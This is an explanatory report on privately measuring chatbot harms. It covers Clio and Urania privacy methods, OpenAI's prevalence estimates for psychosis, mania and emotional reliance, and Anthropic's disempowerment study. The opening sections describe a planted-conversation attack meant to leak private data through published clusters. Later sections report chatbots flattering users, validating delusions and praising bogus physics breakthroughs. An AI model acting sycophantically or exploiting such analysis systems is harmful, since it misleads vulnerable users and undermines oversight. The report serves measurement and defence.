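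The auditors worked from existing clusters, so their result does not apply to planted conversations. Anthropic had considered an attack using planted conversations and judged it possible but far too difficult for the reward. It publishes the dates of a sample only after the study, so an attacker would not know when to act or what question the researchers were asking. The planted conversations would also have to be selected in the random sample, form a tight enough cluster and get past human reviewers.

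Annamalai and colleagues do not accept this. An outside researcher who takes part in a study, or a friend of that researcher, would know its design and could plant matching conversations. Anthropic's threat model includes a malicious researcher, but only one who tries to misuse the study's questions. Annamalai and colleagues also point out that Clio's privacy then depends on how hard it is to feed Claude very large numbers of conversations, perhaps millions, which malicious actors reportedly do already. They think an audit should assume an attacker stronger than the most likely one.

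The researchers are right that the audit left this gap, but random sampling is a better defence than they acknowledge. If a study samples one conversation in 1,000, an attacker would need to plant about 50,000 conversations to get 50 into the sample, and the target's own conversation would still have only one chance in 1,000 of being sampled. This protection does not depend on secrecy or on a model's judgement. Human review is harder to assess because the researchers did not test whether reviewers would spot the disguised version of the attack they built, whose descriptions look harmless. With Claude models, the disguised version worked almost as often as the plain one.

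For an ordinary user of Claude, then, the risk from published clusters is probably small. Nobody has shown a leak from the real system, though nobody has tested it against planted conversations either. Planted conversations could also mislead an early-warning system by making a harm look more common than it is. Anthropic treats this as a research integrity issue and thinks it equally impractical. Differential privacy would not prevent it, because each fake account would count as a separate user.

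### How Urania proves its protection

Liu and colleagues, at Google, designed Urania to do roughly what Clio does with a formal guarantee. It works in five steps:

1. A model summarises each conversation, and an embedding model turns the summary into a list of numbers, much as in Clio.
2. A noisy version of k-means finds the cluster centres. The noise keeps any one conversation from moving a centre by a telling amount. Software then assigns each conversation to its nearest centre, but never publishes the assignments.
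3. The system adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips the clusters whose noisy size is too small.
4. For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. The system counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most frequent ones.
5. A model writes the cluster's title and description from those keywords alone.

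The proof uses two rules, which *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) explains for general readers. If several steps use the private data, their values of ε add up. A step that uses only the output of a private step adds nothing. The total ε is therefore the sum of the values for the centres, the sizes and the keywords, and writing the description does not increase it. Even a careless or malicious model could write the description without breaking the guarantee, because the model is given no conversations. The keyword list also needs protection, so it must come from public data or from a private process with its own ε.

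Urania pays for this in detail. Liu and colleagues ran it on a public set of chatbot conversations and compared its topics with those from a simplified, unprotected copy of Clio. The totals below add up the ε for all the parts, including the keyword list:

| Total ε | Share of topics that Urania recovered |
|---|---|
| No noise | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

Even the strictest of these settings is weak by the standards of the definition, since e^5 is about 148. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the loosest setting to 300 at the strictest. The early losses are the most worrying for anyone looking for unusual harms. When the total went from 17 to 14, Urania lost only 11% of its clusters but 36% of its topic coverage. Liu and colleagues suspect that noisy clustering systematically excludes certain kinds of conversation, but they could not tell which.

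Urania can lose the topic of a conversation. When a user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian, the unprotected system filed the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". "Russian" may not have been on Urania's keyword list. A phrase that deluded users had only begun to share would not be on the list either.

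Language models comparing the two sets of descriptions chose Urania's 62% to 70% of the time, which Knop and Liu attribute to Urania's descriptions being more concise and focused. This is poor evidence that Urania describes conversations well, because both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5 when a model scored each description separately on how well it summarised the original conversation. An analyst looking for a new harm would also want specific descriptions, even awkward ones, more than tidy ones.

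The evidence that Urania resists attacks is better, though its designers' own test adds little to it. They tried to detect whether a sensitive conversation was in the data, and scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the simplified Clio, where 0.5 is guessing. Because their attack barely worked even on the unprotected Clio, it can't show much about Urania's protection. Annamalai and colleagues tried their stronger attack on Urania, with Claude models and ε set to 25. Only 48% of the attacker's confident answers were right, compared with 100% for Clio. At ε = 50 the figure was 65%. The theorem guarantees almost nothing at values that high, so the protection must have come from the practical effect of the noise and the fixed keywords. Kairouz helped write both papers, so the comparison isn't neutral, but Anthropic has published no formal alternative to compare.

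### One conversation or one person

Urania's guarantee covers a single conversation. If Ruth talks to Claude every evening for a month, she contributes 30 conversations, and the privacy losses add up. A guarantee of ε = 1 for each conversation becomes ε = 30 for hiding whether Ruth is in the data at all, which is no real guarantee. This matters most for emotional reliance, because people who depend on a chatbot are likely to talk to it most. Liu and colleagues leave open the problem of how to protect all of a user's conversations together.

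*Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, September 2026) solves this problem for a narrower task. Analysts first fix a list of concepts without looking at the private data. Software gives each text weights on a few of these concepts, totaling at most 1. It then adds up each user's weights and scales the result down if it exceeds a limit B. If B is 1, Ruth's 30 conversations together count for no more than one conversation from somebody else. The system adds up the results for all users, adds noise in proportion to B, and releases a "semantic plan", which lists the ten or so largest concepts with their noisy totals. A language model may turn the plan into prose, and a separate program rejects any claim that the plan does not support.

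The fixed list also helps an early-warning system because its concepts mean the same thing from month to month, at least if the software that assigns them does not change. Urania's clusters, like Clio's, change from run to run, so a cluster about loneliness in January may have no counterpart in February.

But the method cannot discover a concept that is missing from the list, and it often leaves out rare ones that are on it. Razeghi planted records about an invented theme and found that the plan seldom included the theme when there were few such records. Noise is only part of the reason, since a plan limited to ten concepts would leave out a rare harm even without noise. One version of the method adds noise to every total before choosing the largest, so a company using it could also publish the noisy total for a rare harm with no further loss of privacy. Razeghi tested the system on consumer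 complaints and on reviews of beauty products and restaurants, so its performance on chatbot conversations is unknown.

Google already counts this way in the Recorder app on Pixel phones. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how a model sorts the app's transcripts into topics such as reminders and business meetings. Google sees only noisy totals, with ε = 1 for each user. The privacy guarantee comes from how the system adds up the answers, so developers can change the question they ask about the transcripts as often as they like. Even a question designed to single out one person would reveal nothing useful about them.

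Differential privacy protects only what a company publishes, and somebody still holds the conversations. The Recorder system therefore also uses secure hardware, which *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail. Phones encrypt the transcripts, and only approved programs on that hardware can decrypt them, so Google's staff can't read them. Lagzdin and Ramage acknowledge that current hardware of this kind has known weaknesses.

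### What a minimum group size hides

A minimum cluster size can hide rare behaviours even in large samples. Annamalai and colleagues used a minimum of 50 conversations. If a behaviour appears in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, a sample of a million would contain about 10 cases, too few to form a cluster. A sample of five million would contain about 50 on average, but almost half of such samples would fall short of the minimum by chance. A 95% chance of reaching 50 requires about 6.3 million conversations.

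This assumes that every case falls in the same cluster. If the largest cluster gets only one case in five, the sample has to be five times as large, or about 25 million conversations on average. Analyzing that many would cost only about $12,000 at the 2024 estimate of $48.81 per 100,000 conversations. Time would be a bigger obstacle for a smaller company, which might need months to collect them.

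The samples in Anthropic's studies with outside researchers were much smaller, at about 250,000 conversations each. With a minimum of 50 conversations per cluster, a behaviour would have to appear in at least 1 conversation in 5,000 to form one. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums, which would exclude more rare behaviours. Suppose 0.07% of conversations showed signs of psychosis or mania, the share OpenAI estimated for its weekly users. A sample of 250,000 would contain 175 such conversations, enough to meet a minimum of 50 but not 200.

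A larger sample would compensate, but it would also weaken the defence against planted conversations. If Anthropic sampled five million conversations instead of 250,000 from the same traffic, each conversation would be 20 times as likely to be included. The company can avoid this by running the most sensitive searches internally, in the safety version of Clio, which has no minimum cluster size. The public and outside researchers would then have to trust the company's account of what those searches found.

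### What noise hides

Noise costs a count far less. The usual choice, Laplace noise, has a standard deviation (a typical error) of

√2 × B ÷ ε

where B is the most that one user can add to the count. Suppose a company checks a million users and finds 700 with signs of psychosis or mania. If each user adds at most one case and ε is 1, the standard deviation is about 1.4. The published figure might be 699 or 702, and the chance of an error greater than 5 is under 1%. The accident of which million users were in the sample matters much more, since it alone would move the count by about 26 either way.

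The noise adds little error even to counts of very rare signs. A count of 10 varies by about 3.2 from sampling alone, and the noise raises that to about 3.5. This added error does not grow with the number of users, so the companies with the most users lose the least accuracy.

An early warning depends on repeated publication, which requires more noise than a single release for the same privacy guarantee. Each weekly report uses up some of that guarantee for people who appear in all of them. If a company wants a year of weekly counts to stay within ε = 1, the simplest accounting gives each week 1/52 of the total, and the standard deviation of the noise rises to about 74. A doubling from 700 to 1,400 would still be obvious, but a 10% rise would be too small to distinguish from the noise. More refined accounting reduces the noise, and so do monthly reports, though monthly reports take longer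 to reveal a change.

Privacy protections make counts less accurate mainly by preventing checks, rather than by adding noise. If a classifier's specificity fell by 0.1 percentage points, the extra false alarms in a million conversations would be hundreds of times the error from the noise in a single report. Staff who see only totals might miss the change, though they would soon notice it if they could read a few hundred flagged conversations.

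Discovery suffers more, though the formal minimum is fairly low. Slides from a 2026 Google talk, published by the computing association USENIX, describe a system that has a model invent labels for transcripts, such as "business meeting" or "alien encounter", then decides which labels are safe to release. The formula that Liu and colleagues use for a similar choice gives an idea of the limit. With ε = 1, δ = 1 in 100,000 and one label per user, a label needs a noisy count above 11. A label shared by 20 users, less than half the illustrative minimum of 50, would almost certainly pass.

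But those 20 users must share exactly the same label, and deluded users who ask for help with different things would probably get different labels. Urania relies on its clustering and keywords to group such conversations, and formal privacy degrades those parts the most. Clio's clusters keep more detail, but they come with no proof of privacy and still hide small groups.

Privacy protections therefore hinder the discovery of new harms much more than the counting of known ones. Once staff have named a harm and written a good classifier for it, a company can publish its prevalence with a strong privacy guarantee and almost no loss of accuracy. New harms have no name at first and affect few people, so minimum group sizes and noisy clustering are most likely to hide them. Companies will probably have to find such harms through less protected internal searches, or hear about them from users and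 doctors, before they can count them privately.

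## How OpenAI counted users showing signs of psychosis, mania and emotional reliance

OpenAI has published two analyses that look for signs of distress or attachment in ChatGPT conversations. In early 2025, OpenAI staff worked with MIT Media Lab researchers to search more than three million conversations for emotional language. OpenAI explained the method in detail, but most of the analysis covered users of a single voice feature. In October 2025, the company estimated what share of all weekly ChatGPT users showed signs of psychosis or mania, emotional reliance, or suicidal planning, but it revealed very little about how it made these estimates.

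### Twenty-five questions about a conversation

The earlier analysis used EmoClassifiersV1, a set of 25 classifiers that Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) describe in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. Each classifier is a written question that a language model answers with "yes", "no" or "unsure". The instructions tell the model to ignore any fiction the user wants help writing, and let it answer "no" when a message is too short to judge.

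Five top-level classifiers cover broad themes: loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and potential dependence on the chatbot. The other 20, called sub-classifiers, are narrower. Twelve concern the user's messages, such as whether the user seems distressed when the chatbot is unavailable. Six concern the chatbot's messages, such as whether it calls the user "honey" or claims to be sentient. The last two concern a message and its reply together, such as whether the chatbot asks for deeply personal information.

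A sub-classifier runs only if a related top-level classifier returns "yes". Otherwise the software records a "no". This saves a lot of computing, because most conversations contain little emotion. The team ran about 36 million classifications on its three million conversations, or roughly 12 per conversation instead of 25.

The shortcut can miss remarks made in passing. Suppose Ruth, the nurse who would rather talk to a chatbot than go to her sister's dinner, had been using ChatGPT. One sub-classifier flags users who prefer the chatbot to people for emotional conversations, and it might well catch her remark. But it would run only if the model had first detected a broader theme, such as loneliness, and her conversation was mostly about wording a text message. If the first step catches 80% of such cases and the second catches 90% of those passed on to it, together they catch only 72%.

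Long conversations cause a different problem. In one version of the method, the model judges every message separately, and a single "yes" marks the whole conversation. If the model wrongly answers "yes" to one message in 100, a conversation with 100 messages has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. Phang and colleagues tried a correction that asks how likely a smaller random selection of messages would be to contain a "yes":

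score = 1 − C(N − m, K) ÷ C(N, K)

N is the number of messages judged, m is the number that got a "yes", K is the number selected, and C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K messages from N. With K set to 10, one "yes" among 100 messages gives a score of 0.1 instead of 1. When the team tested this on conversations from a randomised trial it ran at the same time, the heaviest users' scores fell somewhat relative to everyone else's, but the overall pattern stayed similar. For ordinary ChatGPT traffic, the model processed each conversation as a whole, so false alarms did not accumulate with each message.

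Nobody at OpenAI read the conversations for this analysis. Software passed them to the classifiers and kept only the resulting labels. However, OpenAI linked the labels to internal user identifiers so it could follow people over time. This method creates a record of how often a particular person seemed lonely or dependent, unlike Clio's published clusters, which describe groups. Phang and colleagues describe no aggregation threshold or added noise, so the privacy of those records depends on who inside the company can see them.

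The team checked each classifier against a small set of internal examples but did not publish the classifiers' recall or specificity. It analysed only conversations in English. Phang and colleagues expect some errors and treat the results as a description of broad patterns. They published the classifiers' wording, which later allowed someone outside the company to run the classifiers on one user's transcript.

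### What the classifiers found

The team began with 398,707 conversations from October and November 2024. Most of the classifiers flagged spoken conversations three to ten times as often as typed ones.

The main analysis covered Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk aloud with ChatGPT. It compared randomly chosen users of the feature with heavy users, meaning anyone who was among its 1,000 most active users on at least one day of the study. Heavy users set off every classifier more often, and they set off some classifiers, including the one for pet names, more than twice as often.

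Even among heavy users, emotional conversations were very unevenly spread. Phang and colleagues studied about 6,000 heavy users who spoke mostly English. For the majority of these users, most classifiers flagged fewer than 1% of conversations, if any. They regularly flagged conversations from the top tenth of users, and for a few people they flagged more than half.

An early-warning system that tracks only the average across users could miss a large change in a small group. If 1% of users went from showing signs of dependence in 20% of their conversations to 40%, the average across all users would rise by only 0.2 percentage points. Phang and colleagues recommend studying the heaviest users separately for this reason.

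The team also fitted a trend line to the emotional language of each heavy user who had been active on at least 14 days. Most lines were flat or falling, but a small group's rose. Some of the declines may come from how users were selected, since they entered the group on an unusually busy day and many would have used the feature less afterwards anyway. The team could not tell whether ChatGPT's behaviour or something in the users' lives caused the increases.

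A survey provides the best evidence that the classifiers measure something real. OpenAI received 4,076 replies and could compare the answers with the labels for about 400 of those users. People who agreed that they considered ChatGPT a friend also triggered the top-level classifiers more often. This is encouraging, but the respondents had chosen to take part, and the correlation does not show how many cases a classifier misses or wrongly flags. The analysis also could not show how common emotional reliance is among all ChatGPT users, because the team had deliberately picked an unusual group.

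### The October 2025 estimates

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published estimates for its whole user base. The numbers of people below assume 800 million weekly users, the figure the Australian Psychological Society and several news outlets used.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |
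| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |

In the last row, the share of users counts only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

Rounding alone makes these figures fairly imprecise. The reported 0.07% could be anywhere from 0.065% to 0.075%, or 520,000 to 600,000 people. The reported 0.01% of messages could be anywhere from 0.005% to 0.015%, so the highest possible value is three times the lowest.

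The share of users who show signs is larger than the share of messages that do, because people in distress also write ordinary messages. If users with signs of psychosis or mania write as many messages as the average user, about one in seven of their messages shows a sign. If they write five times as many, about one in 35 does. Someone who read one random message from such a user would probably see no sign.

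The three groups also overlap, since one person can show more than one sign, but OpenAI did not say by how much. Adding the last two rows gives 2.4 million people, a total that EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* attributes to Wired. The number of people is that high only if nobody belongs to both groups, and it would be 1.2 million if the groups were identical. Futurism made a worse mistake by reporting that 2.4 million people confided suicidal thoughts, twice what OpenAI's figure for that group implies.

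### What counted as a sign

OpenAI wrote a detailed guide, which it calls a taxonomy, for each of the three areas. Each taxonomy describes what a sensitive conversation looks like and how ChatGPT should and should not respond. The one for emotional reliance also distinguishes healthy use of the chatbot from worrying attachment to it. Outside clinicians reviewed the definitions.

The mental health taxonomy covers severe signs, such as those of psychosis and mania, and milder ones, such as isolated delusions. The 0.07% figure refers to possible emergencies related to psychosis or mania, so it may leave out a user who is convinced he has made a great discovery in physics but otherwise seems well. Such a case resembles some of the stories that made the subject urgent, but OpenAI gave no separate figure for isolated delusions.

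More than 170 clinicians helped with the work, and some of them judged whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable. Pairs of clinicians agreed between 71% and 77% of the time, which OpenAI describes as fair reliability. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. If each clinician approved of half the replies at random, they would agree 50% of the time, and 74%, the middle of the reported range, would be about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. If each approved of 80% of the replies at random, they would agree 68% of the time, and 74% would be only six percentage points better than chance.

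These percentages also don't directly measure how reliable the prevalence estimates are, because the clinicians were rating ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI published no figure for how often they agreed that a user showed signs of psychosis. Judging that from a few messages by a stranger is probably not much easier than rating the replies.

### Scores on hard tests

On the same day, OpenAI published a second group of percentages, which measure how well ChatGPT replied to difficult test conversations. In a test with more than 1,000 conversations about mental health, automated graders judged that the updated GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted 92% of the time, up from 27% for the previous version. The score rose from 50% to 97% for emotional reliance, and from 77% to 91% for self-harm and suicide.

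OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), part of a series of safety reports on its models, explains that staff built the tests around cases the company's existing models were getting wrong, so the error rates do not represent average traffic. The 27% therefore does not mean that ChatGPT had been mishandling three-quarters of its conversations with people in distress. Choosing cases this way probably exaggerates the improvement too. A model's replies vary by chance, so even an unchanged model will usually do better when retested on conversations it failed.

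OpenAI also estimated that, in real traffic, replies fell short of its standards 65% less often in difficult mental health conversations and about 80% less often in conversations involving emotional reliance. But it did not publish the starting rates. A 65% reduction would leave ChatGPT mishandling 3.5% of the mental health conversations if it had started at 10%, but 21% if it had started at 60%, which would still be alarming.

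A model's test scores can fall while its performance in live use improves. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), published two weeks later, reports that GPT-5.1 Thinking scored slightly lower than its predecessor on the emotional reliance test, at 0.785 compared with 0.812. The model did better than its predecessor in live use, a result in which OpenAI had high statistical confidence.

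Most of the other live results in that report were too uncertain to support a conclusion. They came from A/B tests, in which a company gives a new model to some users and compares them with users of the old one. Suppose each group contains a million users, of whom 700 show signs of psychosis or mania. If the old model mishandles 70 of those users and the new one mishandles 84, the difference is about what chance alone would produce, even though it is a 20% increase. OpenAI therefore keeps measuring after launch, when many more people are using the new model.

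The two reports also show why OpenAI warns against comparing its figures over time. The August version of GPT-5 scores 0.507 on emotional reliance in the October report and 0.688 in the November report. The model had not changed, so the difference presumably came from the test or the grading. Anyone comparing scores across the two reports could mistake this 18-point difference for an improvement in the model. Prevalence estimates could also change without any change in users' behavior if OpenAI changed its definition of a sign.

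### The arithmetic of rare signs

Even with a fixed definition, something that occurs at a rate of only 0.07% is hard to count. OpenAI has not published the accuracy of its classifiers, so the following example assumes a very accurate one, with 90% recall and 99.9% specificity.

Among a million users, 700 have signs of psychosis or mania, and the classifier flags 630 of them. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 999,300, or about 999 people. In total it flags about 1,629 users, of whom 630 have signs, so its precision is about 39%. A company that published the share of flagged users would report 0.163%, more than twice the true rate of 0.07%.

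If the company knows how often the classifier makes each kind of mistake, it can work backwards to the true share. Let p be the true prevalence and q the share of users the classifier flags. The flagged users are either real cases that it caught or unaffected users that it flagged by mistake:

q = recall × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Multiplying out the last part and collecting the terms that contain p gives:

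q = (1 − specificity) + p × (recall + specificity − 1)

The first term is the share the classifier would flag if nobody had the sign. Subtracting it from both sides and dividing by the bracket leaves:

p = (q + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen correction. In the example, q is 0.0016293, so the numerator is 0.0006293 and the denominator is 0.899. The result is 0.0007, or 0.07%, the share we started with.

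The correction is exact here because we know the specificity exactly. In practice a company has to estimate it, and a tiny error in that estimate can greatly change the corrected count. The table uses the same 1,629 flagged users per million and 90% recall, and varies only the company's estimate of its classifier's specificity.

| Assumed specificity | Corrected prevalence | People, at 800 million weekly users |
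|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 0.170% | 1.36 million |
| 99.95% | 0.126% | 1.0 million |
| 99.90% | 0.070% | 560,000 |
| 99.85% | 0.014% | 115,000 |
| 99.80% | −0.041% | Impossible |

A change of 0.05 percentage points in the assumed specificity can nearly double the estimate or cut it by four-fifths. In the last row, the expected number of false flags exceeds the total number of flags, so the formula gives a negative number of people. Errors in the assumed recall affect the estimate far less. If the company assumed a recall of 80% instead of 90%, its estimate would rise from 0.070% to 0.079%.

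Reviewers would need to check roughly a million users to measure specificity well enough to estimate the corrected prevalence to within a tenth of its value. Suppose they confirm that 10,000 users have no signs, and the classifier flags ten of them. That suggests a specificity of 99.9%, but with so few false flags, the true rate of false flags could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 18 in 10,000. The corrected prevalence could then be anything from zero to about 0.13%.

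Checking a sample of the users the classifier flagged would take less work. If reviewers checked 400 of them and found that 39% really showed signs, the margin of error would be about plus or minus five percentage points. Multiplying that precision by the share of users flagged and dividing by the recall would give a prevalence between about 0.06% and 0.08%. But someone would have to read the most sensitive conversations on the platform, which this kind of analysis is supposed to avoid, and their judgements would have to be reliable.

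Checking flagged users also doesn't reveal the cases the classifier missed. In the example, 70 of the more than 998,000 unflagged users are missed cases, or about one in 14,000. Reviewers could read the conversations of 10,000 unflagged users and quite possibly find none. If the classifier caught 45% of cases when the company believed it caught 90%, the true prevalence would be twice the published one. So OpenAI's estimate could be too high because of false flags or too low because of missed cases, and outsiders can't tell which is more likely.

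### What OpenAI did not publish

OpenAI called the figures its best current estimates and warned that they might change materially. It did not give a margin of error, the number of users it had examined, or the recall and specificity of its classifiers. It also did not say whether it had corrected for users flagged by mistake. If 0.07% is the uncorrected share of users it flagged, the true figure could be much lower. With a recall of 90% and a specificity of 99.95%, for example, it would be about 0.02%, or fewer than 180,000 people.

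OpenAI also did not explain how it turned judgements about messages into a count of users. Suppose a single flagged message is enough to count someone, and a typical user writes 50 messages a week. To wrongly count no more than one unaffected user in 1,000, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one message in 50,000. Heavy users would still be more likely to be wrongly flagged, so a rise in messages per user could look like a rise in distress.

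Georgetown Law (2025) published a critique a week after the estimates appeared. Its three authors, two of them former chief technologists at US consumer protection agencies, objected that OpenAI had not explained why it chose these categories over others, such as substance abuse, or what standards it based its definitions on. They also pointed out that OpenAI had not described its method in detail or promised regular updates. They wanted consistent criteria and repeated measurements so that the public could see whether harm was declining.

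They also questioned whether the clinicians were independent and could influence OpenAI when their advice conflicted with its profits. They suspected that the clinicians had only evaluated finished models. This may be too harsh, because OpenAI says some clinicians wrote ideal replies to mental health prompts and advised on its approach. OpenAI also partly explained its choice of categories. It began with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common emergencies with intense symptoms, and it left out depression because its work on suicide already covered the most acute cases.

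The criticism about method and updates is much stronger. OpenAI could have published the wording of its classifiers, as it did with EmoClassifiersV1, and their error rates without revealing anything about a user. Changing definitions would make regular updates harder to interpret, but the company could run the old and new classifiers side by side for a month and publish both results.

### What a weekly share means

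We can't work out how many people are affected over a year from a weekly share alone. With a weekly share of 0.07%, the yearly share would also be 0.07% if the same users showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, about 0.9% if each episode lasted four weeks and never recurred, and about 3.6% if no user showed signs in more than one week. These figures assume that the same people use ChatGPT all year, but users come and go.

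OpenAI could follow users for a year to count how many ever show these signs, but false positives would add up. A classifier that wrongly flags 0.1% of unaffected users each week would flag about 5% of them at least once over a year, if its mistakes were independent from week to week. These users would far outnumber the real cases, so a yearly count would need a stricter rule, such as requiring signs in several different weeks.

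A flag is based only on the text of a conversation, so it is not a diagnosis, and OpenAI itself refers to possible signs. A flagged user may be joking or describing a brother's symptoms, while someone who is seriously ill may show no signs of it in their chats. Comparing the 0.07% with the rate of psychosis in a medical survey therefore can't show whether ChatGPT users are healthier or sicker than other people.

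The estimates also don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. OpenAI counted everyone with signs of psychosis or mania, including people who were already unwell when they started using ChatGPT and people whose delusions it had challenged. Futurism nonetheless called the estimates perhaps the clearest insight yet into crises that follow when a sycophantic chatbot keeps validating users' delusions.

The earlier research shows how such a comparison can mislead. When Phang and colleagues randomly assigned people to use voice or text in their trial, they found no clear evidence that talking aloud encourages attachment. Among people who chose for themselves, voice users showed far more emotional language than those who typed, probably because people who wanted an emotional conversation tended to choose voice.

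Randomly assigning users to different models and comparing how many show signs of psychosis, mania or emotional reliance would give better evidence. OpenAI already runs A/B tests, but the results it has reported are about the quality of ChatGPT's replies, not whether users become more distressed. Phang and colleagues believe that people should know about and agree to any experiment on their emotional wellbeing, which would rule out quietly testing a model that might make some users worse.

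### Figures since October 2025

As of December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have updated its three prevalence estimates. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), which it published in February, reported more than 900 million weekly users and new tests that simulate long conversations, but gave no new figures for how many users were in distress. In June, Mills Rodrigo (2026) argued in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* that the big AI companies' secrecy was a major reason the public still knew so little.

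OpenAI has published many test scores. In the newer tests, a model plays a difficult user and adapts to ChatGPT's replies, and the score is the share of those replies that follow OpenAI's policies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) found GPT-5.5 Instant broadly comparable to its predecessor. It also said staff had seen no increase in undesirable replies in live experiments, but gave no numbers for those experiments.

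OpenAI's August report, *GPT-5.6* (2026), shows why those numbers would be useful. On the simulated self-harm conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.901, compared with 0.967 for the model it replaced, so the share of replies that broke the rules tripled from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI again said that it had seen no increase in live experiments, and promised to investigate the disagreement. The test may have been much harsher than real life. But bad replies are rare in live experiments, so a real increase could also have been too small to detect. Without a margin of error, nobody outside the company can judge which explanation is right.

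OpenAI has also begun to connect warning signs across conversations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short, temporary notes that a model writes about earlier signs of serious risk, so that ChatGPT can take them into account later. In tests with GPT-5.5 Instant, the notes improved safe replies by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases that spanned several conversations. Similar notes might help a classifier recognise users whose signs are too faint to detect in any single conversation. OpenAI has described its own notes only as a way to improve replies, and they do not yet cover delusions or emotional reliance.

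In October 2026 OpenAI introduced another test, developed with more than 80 licensed experts. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, the test measures whether a chatbot asks the right questions, recognises urgency and encourages people to seek human help. OpenAI also reported that its newer models followed its policies in about 99% of replies in simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model.

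Those results suggest that ChatGPT now responds better to people in distress, but they don't show whether more or fewer of its users are in distress. If 0.07% of users still showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, that would be 840,000 of the 1.2 billion people who used ChatGPT each week in December 2026. But OpenAI has published nothing that would let us check whether the share has stayed the same through more than a year of new models and hundreds of millions of new users.

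## How Anthropic measured conversations that may distort users' beliefs and choices

Anthropic tried to count conversations in which Claude might lead people to false beliefs, to values that aren't really theirs, or to choices they will regret. These harms are vaguer than the distress and attachment that OpenAI's classifiers looked for. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Clio to look for them in about 1.5 million conversations. Their study is the fullest public attempt so far to measure harm of this kind. Unlike OpenAI with its October 2025 estimates, the researchers published the wording of their classifiers and their test results, so outsiders can see how they produced their estimate and how far off it could be.

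### Three ways to lose your own judgement

Sharma and colleagues call the harm situational disempowerment. It occurs when a person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince this person that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into ranking economic growth above nature when they don't really feel that way, or draft a public comment that misstates their position.

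A transcript rarely shows what a person values or what they do after the chat. The researchers therefore measured disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation is of a kind that could distort the user's beliefs or choices. They compare this to seeing a doctor, who controls access to medicines and shapes how patients understand their health. The potential for disempowerment exists even if the doctor never misuses that power. The study's main figures count conversations with this potential, whether or not harm followed.

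Each conversation gets a rating of none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of potential. These examples are adapted from the instructions to the classifiers:

| Kind of potential | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion (beliefs) | Claude lets a minor factual error pass | Claude repeatedly tells an easily distracted user that they could well have ADHD | Claude confirms a user's belief in a government plot |
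| Value judgement distortion | A user asks once whether it was wrong to stop answering a date, and Claude rules that it was | A user asks again and again whether they are being selfish in a family dispute | A user trusts Claude's moral judgement above their own on divorce, parenting, work and politics |
| Action distortion | A user asks what to say to decline an invitation and uses the answer | A user asks whether to text someone, what to write and how long to wait before replying | A user asks Claude what to do about work, relationships, meals and sleep |

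Ruth's request for help declining dinner at her sister's is nearly identical to the example of mild action distortion potential. Most people would see nothing wrong with it, which is a good reason not to read the figures for mild cases as a count of harm.

Beliefs here are claims about facts, such as "you're burned out" or a confident statement about what another person secretly feels. "You deserve better" is a value judgement. The instructions do not count it as value judgement distortion when Claude merely agrees with a moral judgement the user has already made. If Ruth called her sister selfish and Claude agreed, the exchange would not register on that scale, although many people would call the reply sycophantic.

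The researchers also rated four "amplifying factors", which are not disempowerment but might make it more likely:

- authority projection, such as calling Claude "Master" and asking its permission
- attachment, such as treating Claude as a romantic partner
- reliance and dependency, such as being unable to get through the day without it
- vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis or complete isolation

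### From conversation to count

The analysis had four stages. First, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, screened out conversations that were plainly technical or factual. It also removed those in which the user had malicious aims, because the researchers don't think Claude should empower such users. It kept unclear cases. This left 110,233 of the 1,499,397 conversations, or about 7%.

Second, the larger Claude Opus 4.5 rated each remaining conversation on all seven scales. If it found moderate or severe potential for distortion, it also looked for signs that the distortion had happened. Third, it wrote a structured summary of what Claude and the user had done. Fourth, Clio clustered these summaries and described each cluster, using illustrative phrases instead of exact quotations.

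Clio clustered only conversations that already had a given rating, and grouped them by behaviour instead of by request, so it could put users with different delusions in the same cluster. In one cluster, Claude had told users that their theories in physics or mathematics were real breakthroughs. Opus rated these conversations as moderate. They resemble the isolated delusions for which OpenAI gave no separate figure.

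To help choose which categories to measure, Sharma and colleagues had a model summarise anything related to power or empowerment in an earlier set of conversations, then grouped the summaries into clusters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then questioned a researcher about invented borderline cases until it judged that it understood the categories' boundaries.

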